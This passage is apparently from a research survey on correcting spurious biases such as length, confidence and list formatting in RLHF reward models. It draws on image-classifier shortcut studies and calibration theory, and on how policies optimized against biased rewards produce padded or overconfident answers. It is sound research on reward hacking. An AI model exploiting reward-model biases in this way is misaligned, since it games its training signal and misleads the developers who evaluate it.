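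Edited answers are another source, because an edit can change one feature while leaving most of the others alone. Kim, Oh and Lee build answer pairs this way in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* to separate content quality from verbosity. The approach extends to many features with moderate effort, as long as someone can list them. At the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues used, 300 human judgments per feature, checking 20 features takes 6,000 judgments, and checking every pair of features for interactions takes another 57,000. Without human judgments, a developer can't tell that the reward models were wrong about vagueness but mostly right about structure.

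In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that matter for a task, such as factuality and relevance, instead of listing biases. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one quality at a time, and the researchers train the reward model to prefer the better version. These rewrites often change other things too. A clearer answer may also be longer. To counter this, the researchers also pair both versions with an unrelated question, which neither answers, and train the reward model to score them equally.

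The method improved best-of-N selection and raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points. It is attractive when there are many biases because answers have far fewer important qualities than superficial features. However, the equal scores only teach the reward model that style doesn't matter when both answers are irrelevant, so a flexible model could still reward style when both are relevant. The result also depends on the language model that names the qualities and writes the edits, which may have biases of its own.

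Moya and colleagues propose training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The developer picks the winner of each tie at random and mixes the ties with ordinary comparisons. Any reward for a spurious feature then leads to confident wrong predictions on about half of the ties, so training shrinks that reward. If half of the data in the example above are ties with the same measured quality and length differences of variance 1, the weight on length falls from 0.16 to 0.08 and the weight on measured quality rises slightly.

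The theory extends well to many features. If ties vary equally and independently in every spurious feature, the total spurious weight shrinks at least by the factor

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary comparisons, and $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ are the variances of the spurious differences in ordinary comparisons and in ties. The number of features doesn't appear. (The formula assumes unlimited data and small score differences.) Ties shrink a bias without eliminating it, unless the data contain nothing else, and then the reward model would learn nothing about quality.

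Moya and colleagues tested five spurious features together by training a small Llama model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. When the researchers reversed those correlations, accuracy fell from 92% to 64% with ordinary training, but only to 87% when training included ties. Accuracy on data like the training set did not fall. This is good evidence that one correction can reduce reliance on several features at once, in a setting where the researchers knew which features were spurious.

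Some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found this with seven spurious hotel features, by choosing the ties on which the current model's scores differed most. This rule needs no list of features. With 500 such ties, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a simpler model with ten spurious features, some individual ties increased overall reliance on those features. This is probably because training can equalize two scores by adding an opposite bias on another feature, like the offsetting score in the best-of-16 example. A varied set of ties makes this harder because the same opposite bias won't equalize the scores of every pair.

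A program can make a tie between hotels by swapping the irrelevant fields of a profile. For essays or advice, someone has to judge that two responses are equally good, and that judgment can reintroduce the bias. Suppose a rater gives an extra half point for a list. If this rater scores a plain answer and a list equally, the plain answer is actually half a point better, and training on the pair as a tie teaches the reward model to value lists as much as the rater does. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, concedes a similar limit. If developers can only find out what looks good to a careful rater, ties can stop the reward model from favoring what looks good only to a careless one, but they can't improve it beyond the careful rater's judgment.

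## What studies of image and text classifiers show when several shortcuts are present

A developer who knows that a feature is spurious can suppress it, but the model may then rely more on other spurious features. Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before they studied it in reward models. Images are easier to work with because a researcher can paste a photographed car onto a new background and be sure it is still the same car, but can't be as sure that shortening an essay leaves its quality unchanged.

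A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature. The best-known results date from 2020 to 2022 and come from networks that are small by today's standards. Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern but has changed how to interpret it.

### Cars, cows and cartons

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces an image dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The classifier has to label the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object are the two shortcuts, and each is also either urban (an alley, a fireplug) or country (a forest road, a cow). In the training data, each shortcut matches the car's type in 95% of images, independently of the other. Both match in about 90% of images, and neither matches in only 0.25%.

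Their second test, ImageNet-W, uses a shortcut they discovered in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, often the name of a carton factory, so networks learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test image reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The researchers combined ImageNet-W with existing tests for reliance on background and texture to track three shortcuts in natural photographs.

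They compared four families of methods:

- General augmentation alters training images without any knowledge of the shortcuts, for example by pasting part of one image into another.
- Targeted augmentation alters a known shortcut, for example by swapping backgrounds.
- Label-based methods use a record of which background or object each training image contains.
- Label-guessing methods infer that record, usually from the behavior of a partly trained network.

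Methods from every family made at least one shortcut worse. CutMix, a general augmentation, reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 11.2 to 4.8 points but nearly tripled the loss from a misleading background, from 15.3 to 45.0. Label-guessing methods failed in a way that depended on how long the network used for guessing had trained. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network relied mainly on the background, and after two passes it relied about equally on both shortcuts. EIIL, which guesses labels from such a network, increased the loss from misleading objects when it used the one-pass network and the loss from misleading backgrounds when it used the two-pass network.

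The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Changing textures in the training images, for instance, raised the watermark's effect on carton photographs from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 test images per category, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. Outside the carton category, most of the reported increases were below 10% of the original loss.

### Labels for one shortcut or for both

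The label-based methods allow the clearest comparison because the researchers ran each one with background labels, with object labels, and with both. The table gives accuracy for two of the four methods, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and domain-independent training. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error. Domain-independent training gives each value of the shortcut its own output layer.

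| Training | Images like the training data | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Domain-independent, background labels | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
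| Domain-independent, object labels | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Domain-independent, both labels | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

With labels for only one shortcut, all four methods increased the accuracy lost to the other by a factor of 1.21 to 3.90, which is the Whac-A-Mole effect in the paper's title. With labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced both losses. This second result contradicts the claim, often drawn from the two results together, that fixing shortcuts just creates new ones.

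Correcting both shortcuts lowered accuracy on images like the training data to about 90% for three of the methods and to 71.1% for the fourth, which discards training images until all groups are equally large. Some loss is unavoidable because the shortcuts help on such images.

Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, largely avoids this problem. Using it requires knowing what kinds of shortcut exist, but doesn't require labels for individual images. It trains several final layers on top of one shared network, one on the original images and one on each kind of altered image, such as those with swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On ImageNet, the method cut the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 6.2 points and also reduced reliance on background and texture, while overall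 accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

The ensemble itself may matter less than the range of shortcuts it covers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues trained a single final layer on all the altered images together, and it also beat ordinary training on every shortcut test, though usually by less than the full method did.

### A larger loss without more reliance

In all eight one-label experiments, accuracy rose on images where both shortcuts were misleading, though in one case by only two points. There would be no reason to expect this if the network had simply stopped using one shortcut and relied more on the other.

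Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both findings with a simple linear model. The classifier adds up evidence from the object it should recognize, which Alavi calls the core, and from each shortcut. If the cues are independent of each other within each class, the best weight on a cue is the log-odds that it agrees with the correct label. Write $s_c$ for the core's weight and $s_j$ for the weight of shortcut $j$. The classifier is right about an image with a clear core exactly when

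$$s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{misleading}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums include only shortcuts that training has not removed. Removing one shortcut leaves the weights on all the others unchanged.

Suppose the car has weight 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5. The totals are then:

| Image | Nothing removed | Object removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
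| Both shortcuts helpful | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Misleading object | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Misleading background | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both misleading | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Removing the object makes the classifier fail on images with a misleading background, because the object had been offsetting the background, whose weight stays at 3. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 with both shortcuts to −1 without the object, 0.5 without the background, and 2 without either. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group. Removing the background alone is enough here, since the car then outweighs the object.

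The domain-independent results in the UrbanCars table fit this account well. With object labels, accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 58.1% when the object was helpful and 58.4% when it was not, so the network had stopped using the object. Both figures lie between the ordinary network's 82.3% and 28.4%, as they would if reliance on the background had stayed the same, though a moderate increase would also fit. The method that discards images scored 32.9% and 30.7%, near the bottom of that range, so it probably relied more on the background, perhaps because too few images remained for it to learn about cars.

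Alavi also tested the theory on deep networks. In bird photographs where the background and a watermark were both shortcuts, correcting only the background lowered accuracy on images with misleading watermarks from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when only the background was corrected, to 85.8% when only the watermark was corrected, and to 98.2% when both were. In a harder test with four shortcuts added to pictures of cats and dogs, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy went in the direction the theory predicts.

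### When the next shortcut does take over

In the linear model, every useful cue has a weight from the start. Real networks can show full substitution, where they ignore a cue completely while an easier one is available and begin to use it once the easier one is gone.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied which cue a network uses when several predict the label perfectly. In their training images, each color always appeared with the same shape, size and orientation, so a network could solve the task with any one of the four. They tested the networks on new combinations of these cues. Three quite different types of network relied overwhelmingly on color. When the researchers left color out, size became the dominant cue, and the order of the remaining cues did not change. On photographs of faces, networks relied mostly on ethnicity, followed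 by gender and then age. Without ethnicity, gender became dominant.

The order matched the complexity of the cues. A network needed about 1,200 parameters to learn the labels from color, 4,600 from size and 17,600 from shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Far more of a network's possible parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

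Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the preference can be extreme. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using it alone needed fewer straight pieces to classify correctly. Networks given one simple feature and 249 more complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. Scrambling the other 249 did not change the predictions. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Networks preferred the simple feature even when it was only 95% predictive and the complex features were perfectly predictive. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, nor did adversarial training, which trains networks on inputs slightly altered to fool them.

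This simplicity bias explains why suppressing one shortcut may bring out another that no test had detected. Suppressing shortcuts can also lead the network to the feature it should have learned, but perhaps only after developers have removed every shortcut that is easier to learn. The experiments are deliberately artificial, since the cues in real data rarely all predict equally well.

### Knowing every shortcut is sometimes not enough

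Methods given labels for both shortcuts in UrbanCars succeeded, but they may not succeed with more shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) built a digit-recognition task with seven biases, including the color of the digit, the background and the shapes around the digit. Each bias matched the digit in 70% of training images and was unrelated to it in the test. An ordinary network got 42.0% right, while five methods given labels for one bias at a time averaged between 27.2% and 40.6%. Some of these methods relied less on the labelled bias but still exploited the unlabelled ones.

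All five also did worse than the ordinary network when they had labels for all seven biases. Several of these methods divide the data into a separate group for each combination of biases, and seven biases with ten values each give ten million combinations. The same problem appeared in a benchmark of questions about photographs, where Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups and 19.4% with 133,328. Ordinary training scored 44.8%. The correction algorithm for multiaccuracy avoids this particular problem because its groups can overlap, so one response contributes evidence about many of them.

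Learning from Failure did best on the digits, at 56.6%, without using bias labels. It trains a deliberately biased network and then gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. But on UrbanCars, it increased the loss caused by misleading objects from 11.2 to 18.4 points, so it isn't a general solution either.

Newer results on correcting several known shortcuts together are more encouraging. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) train a separate encoder to recognize each known bias, then penalize the main network for sensitivity to the features those encoders detect. They report gains of up to 8% in worst-group accuracy on tasks with two biases. On photographs in which smiling is correlated with both gender and age, *BiasEdit* (2026) reports better results than ordinary training.

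The strongest result comes from Alavi, who randomized every shortcut in the training images while keeping the animal the same. With four shortcuts, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% a network can achieve from the animal alone. With eight, it still reached about 70%. Correcting only four of the eight gave no protection against the other four, and accuracy on images where some of those were misleading fell by an average of 42.4 points.

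These experiments used exact edits. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with exact edits and 72.0% when an image generator made the edits, often because the generator failed to change the background.

### Evidence from text

Evidence about multiple shortcuts in text is scarcer and harder to interpret. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that networks depend more on some shortcuts than on others. They infer that removing a weak shortcut could increase reliance on a strong one, but they base this on an image experiment that added shortcuts rather than removing them. Their method, which randomly hides parts of the input from the network's attention, reportedly made models more robust on both text and images.

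In one of Alavi's experiments, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which models often rely on shared words. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% on a test designed to defeat such shortcuts. Training only on the rewrites that seemed relevant gave 62% to 63%. Broad coverage therefore worked at least as well as trying to identify the right shortcuts first, though all the gains were modest.

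Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten language models. They targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one category at a time, and measured the effect on all four categories. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other categories got significantly worse in 31.5%. One of the techniques subtracts a bias direction from the model's activations, much like the projection method for reward models.

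These results are good evidence that correcting one category can worsen the scores of others, but much weaker evidence that bias moves from one category to another. The score combines stereotyping with coherence, so a technique that merely damages the model will lower it in every category. Targeting professions, for example, made the score for professions worse on average. The researchers also did not try correcting all four categories together, which would have been a more relevant test.

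More capable models will not necessarily rely less on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Many of the studies found that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts, and some found them more prone.

### What carries over to reward models

A reward model is trained as a classifier of pairs. If its score is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry formula is logistic regression on the feature differences between two responses, so much of Alavi's reasoning applies. If the better answer in a pair is long and hedged and the worse one is short and confident, a reward model that favors both length and confidence may rank them correctly because the two biases offset each other. After a length correction, it may rank them incorrectly even though its reliance on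 confidence hasn't changed. To test for substitution, developers should therefore measure how the score responds when only the confidence of an answer changes, rather than infer it from lower accuracy on such pairs.

It also matters to measure changes in the reward model's score, not just count reversed preferences. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi changed one shortcut at a time and checked whether the prediction flipped. In three of five runs, this test found none of the shortcuts, because the other seven kept the prediction the same. Measuring the change in the network's output found all eight.

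Retraining a reward model can cause a real takeover by teaching it a new shortcut, whereas subtracting a length term from a finished score cannot. Suppose annotators' choices lead a reward model to put a weight of 0.4 on length and 0.4 on lists, and that differences in the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. By the approximation $\Sigma w = 2\mu$ from Moya and colleagues, a model retrained without access to length puts a weight of $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ on lists, because lists now also stand in for length. With a correlation of −0.5, the weight on lists would instead fall to 0.2. Blocking both features at once prevents either from standing in for the other, though a third feature still could.

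Faulty edits can also harm methods that retrain on rewritten answers. In the bird photographs, Alavi corrected only the background, then replaced the bird with one of the wrong class in 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network tolerated more errors when the edits covered both shortcuts. The equivalent error in text is a rewrite that is meant to change only an answer's tone but also makes it less accurate, which is much harder to spot than the wrong bird in a photograph.

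Alavi's guarantee about the worst group does not carry over to reward models. It concerns a fixed set of images, and a classifier's mistakes do not change which images it is given next. But a policy trained with a reward model produces more of whatever the reward model overrates, which is why removing only the reward for length could lower quality in the earlier example with two biases. Alavi's theorem has no counterpart to this effect.

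An optimizer also magnifies any small bias that a correction leaves behind, as it did with the half-point bonus for padding. A policy can keep adding words, whereas a background in UrbanCars can only be urban or country. Adapting Last Layer Ensemble to reward models might introduce another weakness, because a policy could learn to write answers that the small classifier assigns to whichever final layer scores them highest.

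## Does a correction that passes on test data survive optimization?

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, such as a benchmark. A correction that looks good there may not work on the responses a policy writes after training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that results on a fixed test set cannot establish that a correction succeeded. However, multicalibration research offers guarantees that carry over from one distribution of responses to another. These findings are compatible because how informative a test is depends heavily on which model wrote the test responses.

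### Four policies with identical test results

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot reliably tell a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection using any measure computed from the original score, corrected score, true reward and listed features of responses in the audit distribution. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, calibration error, the correlation between score and length, and the headline results of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

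The proof uses an example in which each response has a length, a confidence and a quality. The true reward is quality, the proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length from the proxy. In the test data, the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Four developers apply the same correction to the same reward model, but each starts from a different reference policy. Length correlates with the other features differently in each policy's responses.

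For normal distributions, training moves the averages to $\Sigma c/\beta$, as in the earlier example with two biases. Subtracting length therefore changes the average of any other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
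| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four developers have the same reward model and test data, so they get the same test results. A larger benchmark would not help, because the missing information is about the reference policy.

This existence proof does not show how often test results mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Adding more responses per prompt to the test raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a useful but incomplete guide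 to policy performance. In a smaller comparison of four reward models by Hamish Ivison and colleagues (2024), the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, although the policies differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

### Measuring the policies themselves

By the second theorem, the developer can always classify the correction if they also have responses from two policies, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score, and know the responses' true reward and which features are spurious. The proof takes a few lines, because the outcome classes are defined by how average true reward and average features differ between the two policies, and the developer can compute those averages from the responses.

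The theorem nearly restates the definitions, but it has practical consequences. The developer needs only averages, and the method of correction doesn't matter. The same test works for variants of direct preference optimization that penalize length without a separate reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run with both scores, using at least two reference policies from different model families. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and estimating true reward with a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.

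Such a test can show only that nothing went wrong on the features it measured. It also comes after the correction, whereas with a guarantee from multicalibration, the developer would know in advance what kind of correction to make.

### When calibration carries over

The basic result is from a 2022 paper by Michael Kim and others. As *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it, a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated on a new distribution if the class of groups contains the density ratio between the new distribution and the old one. A "group" here can be any weighting of the data, so a response can partly belong to one.

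The reason fits in one line. Let $f$ be the predicted chance that a response beats a random response from the reference policy, and let $W$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, as before. If $w$ is the density ratio, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[f - W\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w\,(f - W)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error that multiaccuracy requires to be small for the group $w$. Applying the same step at each predicted value gives calibration on the new distribution. The equation assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of prompts and responses changes but the chance of winning for any given response does not.

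A tolerance that is small on the old data can become large on the new data. Ye and Li show that the remaining error grows in proportion to the root mean square of the weighting function. They also extend the theory of transfer under weaker assumptions, and stress that its benefits depend on how well sums of the available corrections represent the density ratio.

Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration can also guarantee nearly optimal predictions under covariate shift if the class of groups is rich enough. But for a predictor with ten possible values to have a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible, their bound requires a multicalibration error (itself a squared quantity) below about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, so the theorem is better read as showing what is possible in principle than as a target for developers.

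Optimizing a policy counts as covariate shift if the groups can depend on the whole text, because the quality of a given response doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. But a policy that learns to pad its answers changes how good a typical long answer is. If the groups record only length and tone, this is concept shift, meaning that the relation between the recorded features and quality has changed.

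To handle concept shift, Wu and colleagues let groups depend on the outcome as well as the input. If the class of groups contains the density ratios for a set of possible shifts, then under each of those shifts, relabelling a multicalibrated predictor's values can reduce its squared error by only a small amount. A different model could still do better. A multicalibrated predictor also may not exist. For example, if the outcome itself counts as a group, the predictor must be right every time, which is impossible when judgments are noisy.

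### Calibration under exact optimization

These theorems require the developer to know the density ratio, or at least a class that contains it. This is a strong requirement for an arbitrary shift, but it is easier to meet when the shift comes from optimizing against a reward model, because the developer chooses the score that the policy optimizes. The following argument combines the transfer result with the formula for the optimal policy. It appears to be new, so it has not had the scrutiny that the published theorems have.

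Suppose a developer uses $f$ itself as the reward and trains to the exact optimum under a KL penalty. The density ratio is then $\exp(f/\beta)/Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and the score. So for any prompt $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[f - W \mid x\big] = \sum_v \frac{e^{v/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f = v\}\,(v - W) \mid x\big].$$

If $f$ is calibrated within each prompt on responses from the reference policy, every term in the sum is zero, so the policy's predicted average reward equals its true average reward for any $\beta$. The same holds for best-of-N, where the density ratio depends only on how the score ranks among the reference policy's responses to that prompt.

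Calibration also ensures that training on $f$ cannot lower the average true reward below its level under the reference policy. Training cannot lower the average of $f$ below its reference level, and calibration makes the average of $f$ equal the average true reward under both the reference and trained policies.

The condition does not involve length, tone or any other feature, so in this ideal case the developer needs no list of biases. Responses with the same score may still differ in quality, and the errors on them may cancel. For a given prompt, exact optimization changes the probability of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so errors that cancelled before optimization still cancel afterward.

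Errors that cancel only across answers with different scores can stop cancelling after selection. In the first best-of-16 example, the offsetting score was right on average for long answers and for short ones, but it gave short confident answers 0.95 when only 60% of them were correct. Short confident answers made up 15% of the reference policy's answers and about 93% of the selected ones. The average score after selection was therefore 0.93, while the share of correct answers remained 60%.

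### How errors grow

No real score is perfectly calibrated. Let $\varepsilon$ be the calibration error for a prompt, which is the sum over score values of the absolute value of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\mathbf{1}\{f = v\}(v - W) \mid x]$. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before, since the response has to be among the N samples to be picked. Hence

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\big[f - W \mid x\big]\Big| \le N\varepsilon.$$

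The worst case is plausible. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of responses are overrated by 0.5 and all other scores are correct, so that $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Best-of-64 then picks an overrated response 47% of the time, which makes its predicted reward 0.24 too high on average, compared with the bound of 0.32.

The bound is much tighter if calibration errors are small at every score value. The root mean square of the best-of-N density ratio is at most $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, or about 5.7 for $N = 64$. If the gaps between predicted and observed win rates have a root mean square of 0.02, the predicted win rate under best-of-64 can be off by at most about 0.11. Ye and Li found the same scaling.

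Training with a KL penalty can magnify errors far more. For scores between 0 and 1, the density ratio can reach $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who wants predictable results from an imperfectly calibrated score is therefore better off with best-of-N at a moderate N, or with a fairly strong penalty.

Calibrating separately within each prompt would need many judgments per prompt. A developer who cares only about the average over prompts needs fewer. *InfAlign* replaces each raw score with the response's rank among reference responses to the same prompt. If the prediction depends only on that rank, the density ratio is the same function of rank for every prompt (apart from the effect of ties). The developer can then pool judgments across prompts and check how often responses of each rank win. But errors on different kinds of prompt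 may cancel in the pooled data, so the policy could still get worse at, say, medical questions.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

The guarantee concerns calibration on responses from the reference policy. In the proof of the first theorem, the test responses have independent features and don't come from any of the four reference policies, which all produce responses with correlated features. If each developer had tested on responses from their own reference policy, the test results would have differed.

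Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the audit distribution is the reference policy's and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate how the two optimal policies would differ by reweighting the test responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, first with the original score and then with the corrected one. The paper regards this as evaluating the trained policies using reference samples, so it fits the second theorem and is not an exception to the first.

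The theorem applies to most public benchmarks, whose responses come from many models, often different from the one a developer wants to train. A reward model that is perfectly calibrated on such a benchmark could be badly calibrated on the reference policy, the one that training starts from. At least some of the audit data should therefore come from that policy.

### Limits of the guarantee

A score that gives every response 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because responses from the reference policy beat each other half the time. Training on it changes nothing, however. Calibration protects against overestimating improvement, but a developer also needs a score that distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Calibrating a score can also lower true reward, for instance if the uncorrected score exaggerated real differences in quality and so pushed the policy harder toward good responses.

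A more serious limit is that tiny errors can matter if they affect responses that the reference policy hardly ever writes. Suppose one bad response has a probability of one in a million and a score of 1, although it always loses. All the other responses have a score of 0.5 and win half the time. The calibration error is just 0.000001, and a test of 100,000 responses would probably not include the bad one at all. Best-of-64 would almost never pick it. But with $\beta = 0.03$, the exact optimum writes it about 94% of the time, and the true win rate falls from 50% to about 3%. (Lamparth and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$ in their experiment with a length penalty, though 600 training steps would not normally reach the exact optimum.)

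According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) shows that low expected error in a reward model does not in general guarantee low regret, even when training has a KL penalty. Regret is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. The mismatch between error and regret arises when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Reweighting reference samples also becomes unreliable for these responses.

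Real training can also depart from the formula. Gradient updates change many responses at once, and may favor some responses over others with the same score because they are easier to learn. Suppose two kinds of response both score 0.6, but one wins 90% of the time and the other 30%. If the reference policy produces them equally often, the score is calibrated because the average win rate is 60%. If training then makes the weaker kind four times as common as the stronger, the true win rate drops to 42% while the predicted rate stays at 60%.

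Multicalibration over features gives some protection here. If the weaker responses are the shorter ones, calibrating long and short responses separately at each score would expose the difference. The transfer result covers any density ratio that depends only on the prompt, the score and the features in the class. So the class should contain the spurious features along which training is likely to depart from the ideal, but it doesn't have to contain every spurious feature. Developers can further limit the damage by training in short rounds, which produce smaller density ratios, and collecting new judgments on the current policy's responses before each round.

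### A length correction that worked only on pooled data

The importance of working within each prompt is clear from the re-test of the length correction by Huang and colleagues. As noted earlier, the correction cut the pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 but did not reduce the average strength of the correlation among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues also give the results for each of the five reward models under best-of-64:

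| Reward model | AlpacaEval: same-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate against uncorrected | GSM8K: same-prompt correlation | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
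| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the four strongest models all ended up preferring shorter answers to the same prompt. Three of them had preferred longer answers before, and the Allen Institute model's existing preference for shorter ones grew. On GSM8K's math problems, all five models ended up preferring longer answers, although the four strongest had shown almost no preference about length before.

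A pooled estimate can go wrong in this way because it mixes how score varies with length within a prompt and how it varies across prompts. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 per unit of length among answers to the same prompt, but a prompt's average score rises by 0.5 per unit of average length. If half of the variation in length is between prompts, the pooled slope is 0.3. Subtracting it makes the pooled slope zero but leaves a slope of −0.2 within each prompt. The opposite probably happened on GSM8K, where harder problems tend to have longer answers with lower scores. A correction based on the pooled data would then add a reward for length.

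The fix is simple in principle. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of their correction that first subtracts each prompt's average score and average features, so that only differences between responses to the same prompt count. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt therefore makes no difference.

The correction did modest damage in this test. Win rates stayed within two points of 50%, and the only large loss in accuracy was 3.6 points, for the Allen Institute model. The researchers also used default settings instead of tuning the correction to each reward model. In the original experiments by Huang and colleagues, training policies on corrected scores with direct preference optimization raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. The correction can therefore help under optimization, but a pooled correlation near zero does not show whether it will.

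### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had reported enough to establish a clean success.

In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting. For instance, the data balancing from *A Long Way to Go* lowered a reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A judge preferred the policy trained with balancing to one trained without it only 44% of the time on a second dataset, but 57% of the time on a third. The evidence against two of the five, including the projection method by Fein and colleagues, comes from the re-test rather than the original papers.

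Another twelve papers reported that policies improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. Those that measured anything besides task performance usually measured length. Srivastava and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N and found them 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with their reward model than with the uncorrected one. The remaining thirteen either did not measure how the correction affected a policy's true reward or did not separate that effect from other changes. No paper in the review measured how confident the trained policy's responses were.

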